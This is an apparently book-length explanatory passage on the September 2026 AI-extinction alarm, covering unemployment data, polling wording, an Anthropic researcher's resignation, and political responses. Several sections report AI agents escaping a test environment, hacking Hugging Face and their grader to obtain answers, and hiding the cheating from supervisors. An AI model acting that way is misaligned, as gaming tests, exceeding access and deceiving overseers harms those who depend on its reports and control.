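A gap this large can have little effect on national unemployment. If young workers in exposed occupations would normally hold 3 percent of all jobs, a 19 percent shortfall is about 0.6 percent of all jobs. Many of the people affected will also have found other work. This fits the conclusion of Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, who wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

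AI may not explain the whole gap. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Companies that want to shrink often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people most. But the gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025, which is harder to explain by a slump that began years earlier.

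Evidence from other countries is less clear. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young people in Canada were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI.

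So far, these figures fit a slow decline in entry-level job openings better than a collapse. They can't rule out a later collapse, since most of the memo's crisis takes place in 2027 and 2028.

### Easy to picture, and fast

Most adults have lost a job or know someone who has, and many remember the 2008 recession. People can therefore recall real examples, which they can't do for extinction. They can also picture the consequences, such as missed mortgage payments or a worse job. This may be one reason messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey.

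People can also test part of the unemployment story by trying AI on their own work, which they can't do with stories of an AI takeover. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Ken Griffin, who founded Citadel and Citadel Securities, called AI "garbage" at Davos but said in May 2026 that he had gone home "fairly depressed" after realizing what it could now do. But seeing AI do part of a job doesn't show whether an employer will cut the job or give the person other work.

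News outlets keep reporting layoffs linked to AI, though the causes are often unclear. When the payments company Block cut jobs in February 2026, van Geelen said people could argue over whether AI or excessive hiring during the pandemic was responsible. Readers who attribute every such layoff to AI will overestimate how often AI causes them.

Stories of mass unemployment, like stories of a fast takeoff, assume that AI will improve too quickly for institutions to adapt. But the argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* is stronger against the unemployment stories, because mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to reorganize their work at about the same time, while the decisive changes in *AI 2027* happen inside one company.

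The harm done by a given number of job losses also depends largely on how quickly they happen. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month. If AI eliminated 10 million jobs over two years, roughly as in the memo, it would add about 417,000 layoffs a month, or a quarter more than usual. Spread over 15 years, the longest period van Geelen suggested, the same losses would add about 56,000 a month, or 3 percent.

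## The alarm of September 2026 and what polls measured

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a post on X. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views, nearly twice the total reported for Matt Shumer's February essay about jobs. Over the next three weeks, several polling organizations asked Americans about the danger of AI. Their results are easy to misread because their questions differed slightly and few of them had asked the same question before.

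### The resignation and the replies

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure of a race in which researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call that work fake.

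Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic soon backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

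The story quickly reached television. On September 9, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC program *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball (2026), describes the exchange and criticizes journalists for rarely asking what the estimate was based on. The same week, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety (Fortune, 2026). By Saturday, *America's great AI freakout has begun* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described worries that had spread to workplaces and homes.

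Coxon's evidence was his own account of what insiders believed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the race would push it to cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Axios' journalists wanted Congress to take the warnings seriously, but admitted that the claims were "impossible to validate or appraise".

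### Why this warning spread

Better-known people had said much the same thing to far less effect. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier warnings. Jan Leike got 6.1 million views when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of neglecting safety. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got roughly 1 million views in two days. All three men gave up jobs at leading AI companies, so that does not explain why Coxon's post got at least 20 times as many views as either of the others.

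Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. That is a better sign of sincerity than resigning after they had vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Axios first reported this when the post already had over 115 million views, so the news cannot explain most of the post's reach.

The agreement from inside the company has more support as an explanation. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote the next day, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, that a former employee making such claims was nothing new and that the replies were more shocking. His article also shows how the replies gave commentators a second story. Employees had spoken out together before. In July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately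 pacing" AI development, but that request was much milder than saying AI could kill everyone. Still, without figures for how fast Coxon's post was spreading before and after Hubinger's reply, nobody can say how much the reply added.

The simple number probably mattered less. Hinton had already put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and in the AI Impacts polls, a figure from experts was the least persuasive argument of all. A number does make a convenient headline, and this one came with a short deadline. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent chance over ten years means a yearly risk of

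1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1 percent

This is several times the current annual risk of death for an American in their late twenties. A danger on that scale concerns the reader personally, whereas a danger by 2100 may seem to concern someone else. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments on AI messages changed only the deadline.

Recent news had also made the warning easier to believe. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment that summer, and people were still arguing about an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) pointed readers to PBS coverage of AI agents that hack systems without human input, and Coxon himself cited recent cyber incidents. People who had just read about an AI escaping a test could picture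 a larger escape. Sharma's warning, from the same company, came before the summer's incidents and reached few people, which fits this explanation.

But other things changed between February and September. Lichtenberg stresses the growing opposition to data centers, which became a majority view in February and March. By the time of Coxon's post, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not good, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. People angry about their electricity bills may be more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, but nobody has shown that they were the ones who shared the post.

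Luck may explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg cites the idea of an availability cascade, developed by the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. Whether a cascade starts can depend on something trivial, such as which large account shares a post first. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download songs by unknown bands after seeing what others in their group had downloaded. One song finished first out of 48 in one group and 40th in another.

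The replies from inside Anthropic and the summer's news are therefore the best-supported explanations, but the evidence for them comes from comparing a few episodes that differed in many ways. A very similar post might have drawn little attention a week earlier.

### "Risk", "concern" and "likely"

The most quoted poll was by the London firm Public First for POLITICO. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That total consists of 17 percent who called it "almost certain" that AI could do so, 20 percent who called the risk "significant" and 26 percent who called it moderate.

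In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Before the alarm, the magazine The Argument had asked voters whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Jain (2026) reports the result in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | What people judged | Result |
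|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for POLITICO | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern about a threat to human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |

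The same person could belong to the majority in all three polls. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might reasonably call that a moderate risk and be concerned about it without thinking it likely.

A poll's headline figure depends as much on the cutoff as on the choice of word. If POLITICO had reported only those who called the risk significant or almost certain, its headline figure would have been a minority, 37 percent. Quinnipiac's would also have been a minority, 38 percent, if it had reported only people who were very concerned.

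Journalists sometimes changed the meaning again. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes POLITICO's respondents as afraid, although they had rated the size of a risk. In the spring of 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 Americans how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose several answers. Fifty-four percent chose "cautious" and 23 percent chose "scared".

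The polls also differed in date and sample, so some of the gap between 27 and 63 percent could be a real change in opinion after June. YouGov's older polls are a better test of the effect of wording. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. Forty-six percent were concerned about AI, which ranked fifth behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change, and 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

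So asking people whether something is "likely" does not always produce a small minority who say yes. YouGov offered "somewhat likely" as an answer, which people seem to use loosely. A quarter of respondents said that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, and a quarter were concerned about one. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes in the poll, so some of the people who worry about AI in such polls would apparently worry about almost anything the pollster named.

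Naming a cause also raises concern. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning any particular danger, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons causing that end, 66 percent said they were concerned. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, since nuclear war is only one way humanity could end.

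Smaller changes in wording made little difference. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the technology leaders' warnings, and 60 percent with both the warnings and the critics' reply. With roughly 330 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

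### Pausing, stopping and slowing down

The September polls seem to conflict on what Americans wanted done about AI. In POLITICO's poll, 48 percent said AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac's results help explain this. Its poll offered four choices, and 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. POLITICO's main choice was between pausing and carrying on, so people who wanted to slow down had to pick one, and some probably picked the pause.

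This preference predated Coxon's warning. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent favored slowing or stopping, counting both groups together. In May 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The questions differ, so the match is partly a coincidence. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such limits, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe.

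### A jump in September or a longer rise

To find out whether the alarm changed opinion, a pollster needs to ask the same question before and after it. YouGov, which has the longest series on extinction, asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey on the same possibility, and YouGov (2025) reports two later ones.

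| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern was high in April 2023, just after the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter, and then fell by ten points. By June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned, it had regained most of that loss. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only slightly larger than the polls' sampling error. The earlier fall is clearer, and suggests that concern can fade when news coverage shifts to other subjects.

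YouGov surveyed 2,177 people between February 18 and March 1, 2026 (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026). It asked a broader question, whether "a technology" would end the human race, and reported that 41 percent were concerned. This result doesn't show that concern about AI had fallen. AI is a technology, so the figure should logically be at least as high as the one for AI, but people react more to a named danger than to a general one.

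Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the alarm. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and by March 2026 the figure was 55 percent, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). After three weeks of headlines about extinction, it was 53 percent. This is good evidence against a sudden change in how Americans feel about AI in general. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, since a person can come to fear a catastrophe in 2032 and still find AI useful at work.

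Other series also rose before September, though not all of them:

- The share of Americans who told Bentley University and Gallup that AI does more harm than good went from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, as Semafor reported.
- The share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).
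- In June 2026, 52 percent told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. Pew had found exactly the same figure in the summer of 2023.

There is also some evidence of a jump. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from September 18 to 21, and its title suggests a recent change. A temporary rise in concern about extinction would also fit what happened in 2023. But the large majorities in the POLITICO and Quinnipiac polls don't show a jump, because neither poll has an earlier result on the same question for comparison.

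### Liberals and conservatives

The clearest long-term change is that liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives' concern has stayed level. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the 2026 figures at 61 and 44 percent.

Two poll results three years apart cannot show when the change happened, but Democrats and Republicans already differed before Coxon's post. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending the human race. In late 2024, Rutgers had found Democrats more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, but by August 2026 Republicans were more confident.

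Cues from politicians people trust are a likelier main cause than frightening stories. Conservatives saw the same films and many of the same headlines as liberals, so the stories should have raised their concern too. President Trump dismissed warnings about extinction, and his administration had made faster AI development a national goal. Liberals may have come to distrust AI partly because they distrusted the people promoting it. None of the surveys tested this explanation directly.

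The split is also smaller than in YouGov's figures when people are asked about risk. In the POLITICO poll, 60 percent of 2024 Trump voters and 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

### The record of failed alarms

John Mueller, a political scientist who has long argued that people exaggerate threats, thought the alarm resembled earlier ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) recalls a British prime minister's warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. Others later described Japan, China and terrorism as threats on a similar scale. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) had made a similar argument in April, with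 pollution and overpopulation among its examples.

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that catastrophe is certain. It is weaker evidence against a forecast of 10 percent. A simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, is

P(next alarm is right) = 1 / (n + 2)

where n is the number of alarms that have failed so far. After ten failures the answer is about 8 percent, and it takes about a hundred to bring it down to 1 percent. The rule is crude, because it treats every alarm as equally well founded. Several of Mueller's examples also concern the same nuclear war, so they are not separate tests.

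Another problem with counting failed predictions of extinction is that nobody would be alive to count a successful one. This objection applies only partly to Mueller's list, because people would have survived many of the wars and collapses on it and could have recorded them. But one alarm on the list was half right. The next European war did come and killed tens of millions of people, though the armies almost never used the chemical weapons that people had feared.

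Mueller also objects that nobody can prove a 10 percent forecast wrong. If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, the alarmists can say they were 90 percent right. He is correct about any single forecast of this kind, including a reassuring one-in-a-thousand forecast. Nearer-term predictions by the same people are a better test. On September 12, Dario Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By September 2027 people should have a better idea of whether he was right, although he wrote only "might be able to," so the absence of such an attack would not prove him wrong.

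The commentator Andrew Sharp thought Amodei had already failed this test. Sharp (2026), *Some of All Fears*, points out that Amodei was among the OpenAI researchers who thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that he had predicted unemployment of up to 20 percent. But OpenAI's stated worries about GPT-2 were fake news and spam, and the unemployment forecast extends to 2030. Sharp's arguments about obstacles are stronger. He argues that biological weapons are very hard to make, that a nuclear launch requires several people, and that banks keep copies of their records offline. Experts can check each of these claims, and anyone who expects AI to kill everyone has to explain how it would overcome or avoid such obstacles.

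### Is doom a sales pitch?

Ball thinks the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on the public. He accepts that the industry drew on a long history of stories about intelligent machines, but thinks it has been allowed to decide what the debate is about. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

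The story was familiar long before ChatGPT, so the industry did not invent it. Some of the strongest warnings also come from outside the companies, including Yudkowsky and Soares' book, which Ball himself mentions. Ball's claim about predictions does not fit Todd's comparison, in which the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. But Ball is right that skill in training models does not make someone an expert on how a civilization could end. That question also involves biology, military security and politics, on which Hubinger has no special authority.

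In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), the media scholar Michael Serazio accepts that the danger may be real and the warnings sincere, but thinks the warnings still advertise the product. He reasons that if AI can wipe out civilization, people will assume it can also handle work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors will pay more for a technology that sounds immensely powerful.

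Coxon's lost shares do not refute Serazio's claim, which is about the effect of the warnings and not about anyone's motives. Testing it would require evidence on whether investors or customers valued the companies more highly after hearing that AI might kill them. By September the supposed advertising had not worked well on the general public, though investors may have reacted differently. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

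A cruder version of the charge is that the warnings are a deliberate trick. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry announces that it will kill everyone. That does not fit September, when AI was already in the news and OpenAI's leaders had issued warnings days earlier. Axios journalists had also talked for months with dozens of people at the companies and found them increasingly frightened. Those people knew they were talking to journalists, so this is not proof, but together with Coxon's resignation it makes a simple trick unlikely.

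About half of the respondents to POLITICO's poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, and 26 percent thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

### The claim of an organized campaign

Some critics see a political plan instead of a commercial one. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means frightening the government into passing rules that a company's smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Axios reported similar accusations against Anthropic and OpenAI after Coxon's post.

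Groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety openly organize efforts to spread concern about AI. Coxon's warning reached an audience that these groups had been trying to persuade for years.

Connecting them to the post itself is much harder. Several Anthropic employees replied within about a day, which could mean that they had planned it together, or that they already agreed and saw a post that everyone was reading. The content does not fit a company plan well. Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most important safety problem. Fortune (2026) noted that most such public criticism had until then been aimed at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely escaped it.

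Nor would proof of a campaign settle whether the warning was true, since doctors and tobacco companies both campaigned over whether smoking causes cancer.

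## What the alarm changed in policy, elections and conduct

In the three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the heads of three AI companies endorsed slower development, President Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. The alarm over Coxon's post did not cause all of this, since some of it had begun earlier and an incident in July had given another reason to act. More than a thousand AI agents escaped containment during an OpenAI safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

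In the table, a firm link means people were openly responding to the alarm. A possible link means the event followed the alarm but had another likely cause, and a weak link means other causes explain the event well without the alarm.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Link to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Senator Bernie Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence | None, since it came first |
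| September 10–14 | Trump dismisses fears of extinction | Firm |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower AI development | Possible |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Possible |
| September and November | The United States and China discuss AI guardrails | Weak |
| November 3 | Midterm elections and votes on data centers | Weak |
| November 18 | Public figures call Anthropic unsafe | Possible |

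### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". He gave two reasons for wanting one now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thought more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

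He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with some way of verifying that everyone complies.

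Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second is harder, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two of research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

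Gaining that much time would take a large slowdown. Suppose that critically dangerous models are five doublings of METR's time horizon away. At the pace METR measured in November, they would arrive in

5 × 3.6 = 18 months

If companies advanced at half that pace, the same models would take 36 months, 18 months longer. The five doublings are hypothetical, and a time horizon is only a rough measure of danger, but the example shows why a small delay to each new model would not be enough.

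The essay's contents point to causes that predate the alarm, although its timing suggests a link. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, and his title echoes *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter in which employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow development. Its signers included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The alarm may have led Amodei to publish sooner or use stronger words, and his employees' public comments gave him a reason to explain the company's position.

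Other chief executives quickly supported him. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes the proposal as gaining support among the largest companies. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk also responded favorably. These endorsements committed the executives to little, since neither the essay nor the replies set a date by which anyone had to slow down.

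Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the companies police themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up, especially if everyone slows by the same amount. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits, but not a reason to reject them. Outside evaluators with real access could embarrass Anthropic as easily as its competitors.

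Stocks slipped on the Monday morning after the call, ABC News reported, because slower development could reduce demand for chips and data center materials. If talk of danger works as advertising for AI, as Serazio argued, it apparently stops doing so when it comes with a proposal to build less.

### A bill that came before the alarm

Sanders called for a pause in August and announced his bill on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned. Walker describes him as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders's announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, but there is no documented connection between the bill and Coxon's post.

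Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the details of the bill on September 23. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need the agency's approval to release their most advanced systems. People who violated the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

The bill's hardest problem is deciding what to ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans. In November, models already matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Depending on how a court read "broad range", the ban might cover products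 that people use every day.

The summary's other test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test for it directly without risking that outcome. An agency would have to test for component abilities, such as breaking into computers or resisting shutdown, and then judge whether together they would be enough for a takeover.

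Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill was still unlikely to pass, since Congress had failed to agree on much weaker rules.

The alarm gave the subject a larger audience. *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (Janssen, 2026) reports that many politicians wanted immediate action because of that week's news from Anthropic. Senator Chris Van Hollen told Common Dreams that the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Cappelletti also describes possible 2028 presidential candidates rushing out proposals. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate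 AI, and Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up an existing California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom's order shows that an alarm can change a policy's timetable without creating the policy.

### Trump and the "hoax"

By September 10, Trump had rejected warnings that AI could cause human extinction and said his priority was staying ahead of China (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). Three days later, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen (Reuters, *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026).

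On September 14 he called himself the "Hoax Buster" in a series of posts. He described the hoax as a belief that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He chose the version of the fear that is easiest to picture and laugh at. Two days earlier, Amodei had warned about software that hijacks computers, which requires no robots and resembled an attack that had already happened on a smaller scale.

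Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that would bankrupt it. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense. But if the rules would ruin the companies, the leaders' support for the rules is evidence that their worry is sincere. The question is a better argument against the view that the companies want regulation to profit from it.

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump turned a long technical debate into a partisan one by grouping the warnings with climate change and his impeachments. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic, while his adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts suggested that it was a coordinated operation tied to the election. Basu also notes that Trump had favored fast AI development from the start. The alarm therefore changed how he talked about regulation more than it changed his policy. It may also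 have made it more awkward for him to change course later, since he had publicly committed himself to the view that the danger was imaginary.

### The White House accord

On September 29, two weeks after those posts, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and announced an AI safety agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, signed it. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, whereas Amodei called it only "a start".

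The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
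| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

A company could meet all the December deadlines by hiring people and publishing a plan. Stan points out that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. Still, an auditor with a contract and access to a company's systems could find problems that a public pledge would not reveal, so the accord's value depends largely on what the auditors may see and publish.

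The accord looks more like a response to the summer's hacks than to the fear of extinction. Its technical controls are meant to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Something close to that happened to Hugging Face. Basu likewise presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The alarm may have made the meeting more urgent, particularly with an election five weeks away, but no official account establishes this.

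The day's agenda also included speeding up AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump supported rapid construction of data centers despite local opposition. The following week, he announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The title of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) indicates that the White House also wanted them to prevent excessive regulation.

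Voluntary promises can acquire some legal force. After the midterm elections, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making such promises and to check that they matched what the companies told Congress and regulators. US consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that advertises a safety practice it does not follow may violate that law even if no law required the practice.

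Altman separately decided to delay selling OpenAI shares to the public, which could have cost the company more. Basu reports that he said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". He announced the delay on the day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacks. The delay was probably easier for OpenAI because it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

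### Guardrails with China

An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than most domestic rules, because neither country wants to slow down alone. Cappelletti quotes Sanders comparing the task to Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Those negotiations led to treaties that let inspectors visit bases and count missiles. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that nobody has an accepted way to count or inspect the training of AI models in another country.

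After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not describe them. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke quotes the Chinese account, which called for keeping AI "always under human control".

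The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most specific claim, that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed on a narrower version in November 2024, almost two years before the alarm, when they said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

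Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His remark in Shenzhen was a change in tone, and the hacks, the warnings and China's wishes could all have contributed. An incident channel could also be useful if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers and the first country's government needed to explain that the attack was an accident. Neither the remark nor the channel limits how fast either country develops AI.

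### Jobs, electricity and children in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so AI isn't needed to explain the result. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published in the AI policy publication Transformer, AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

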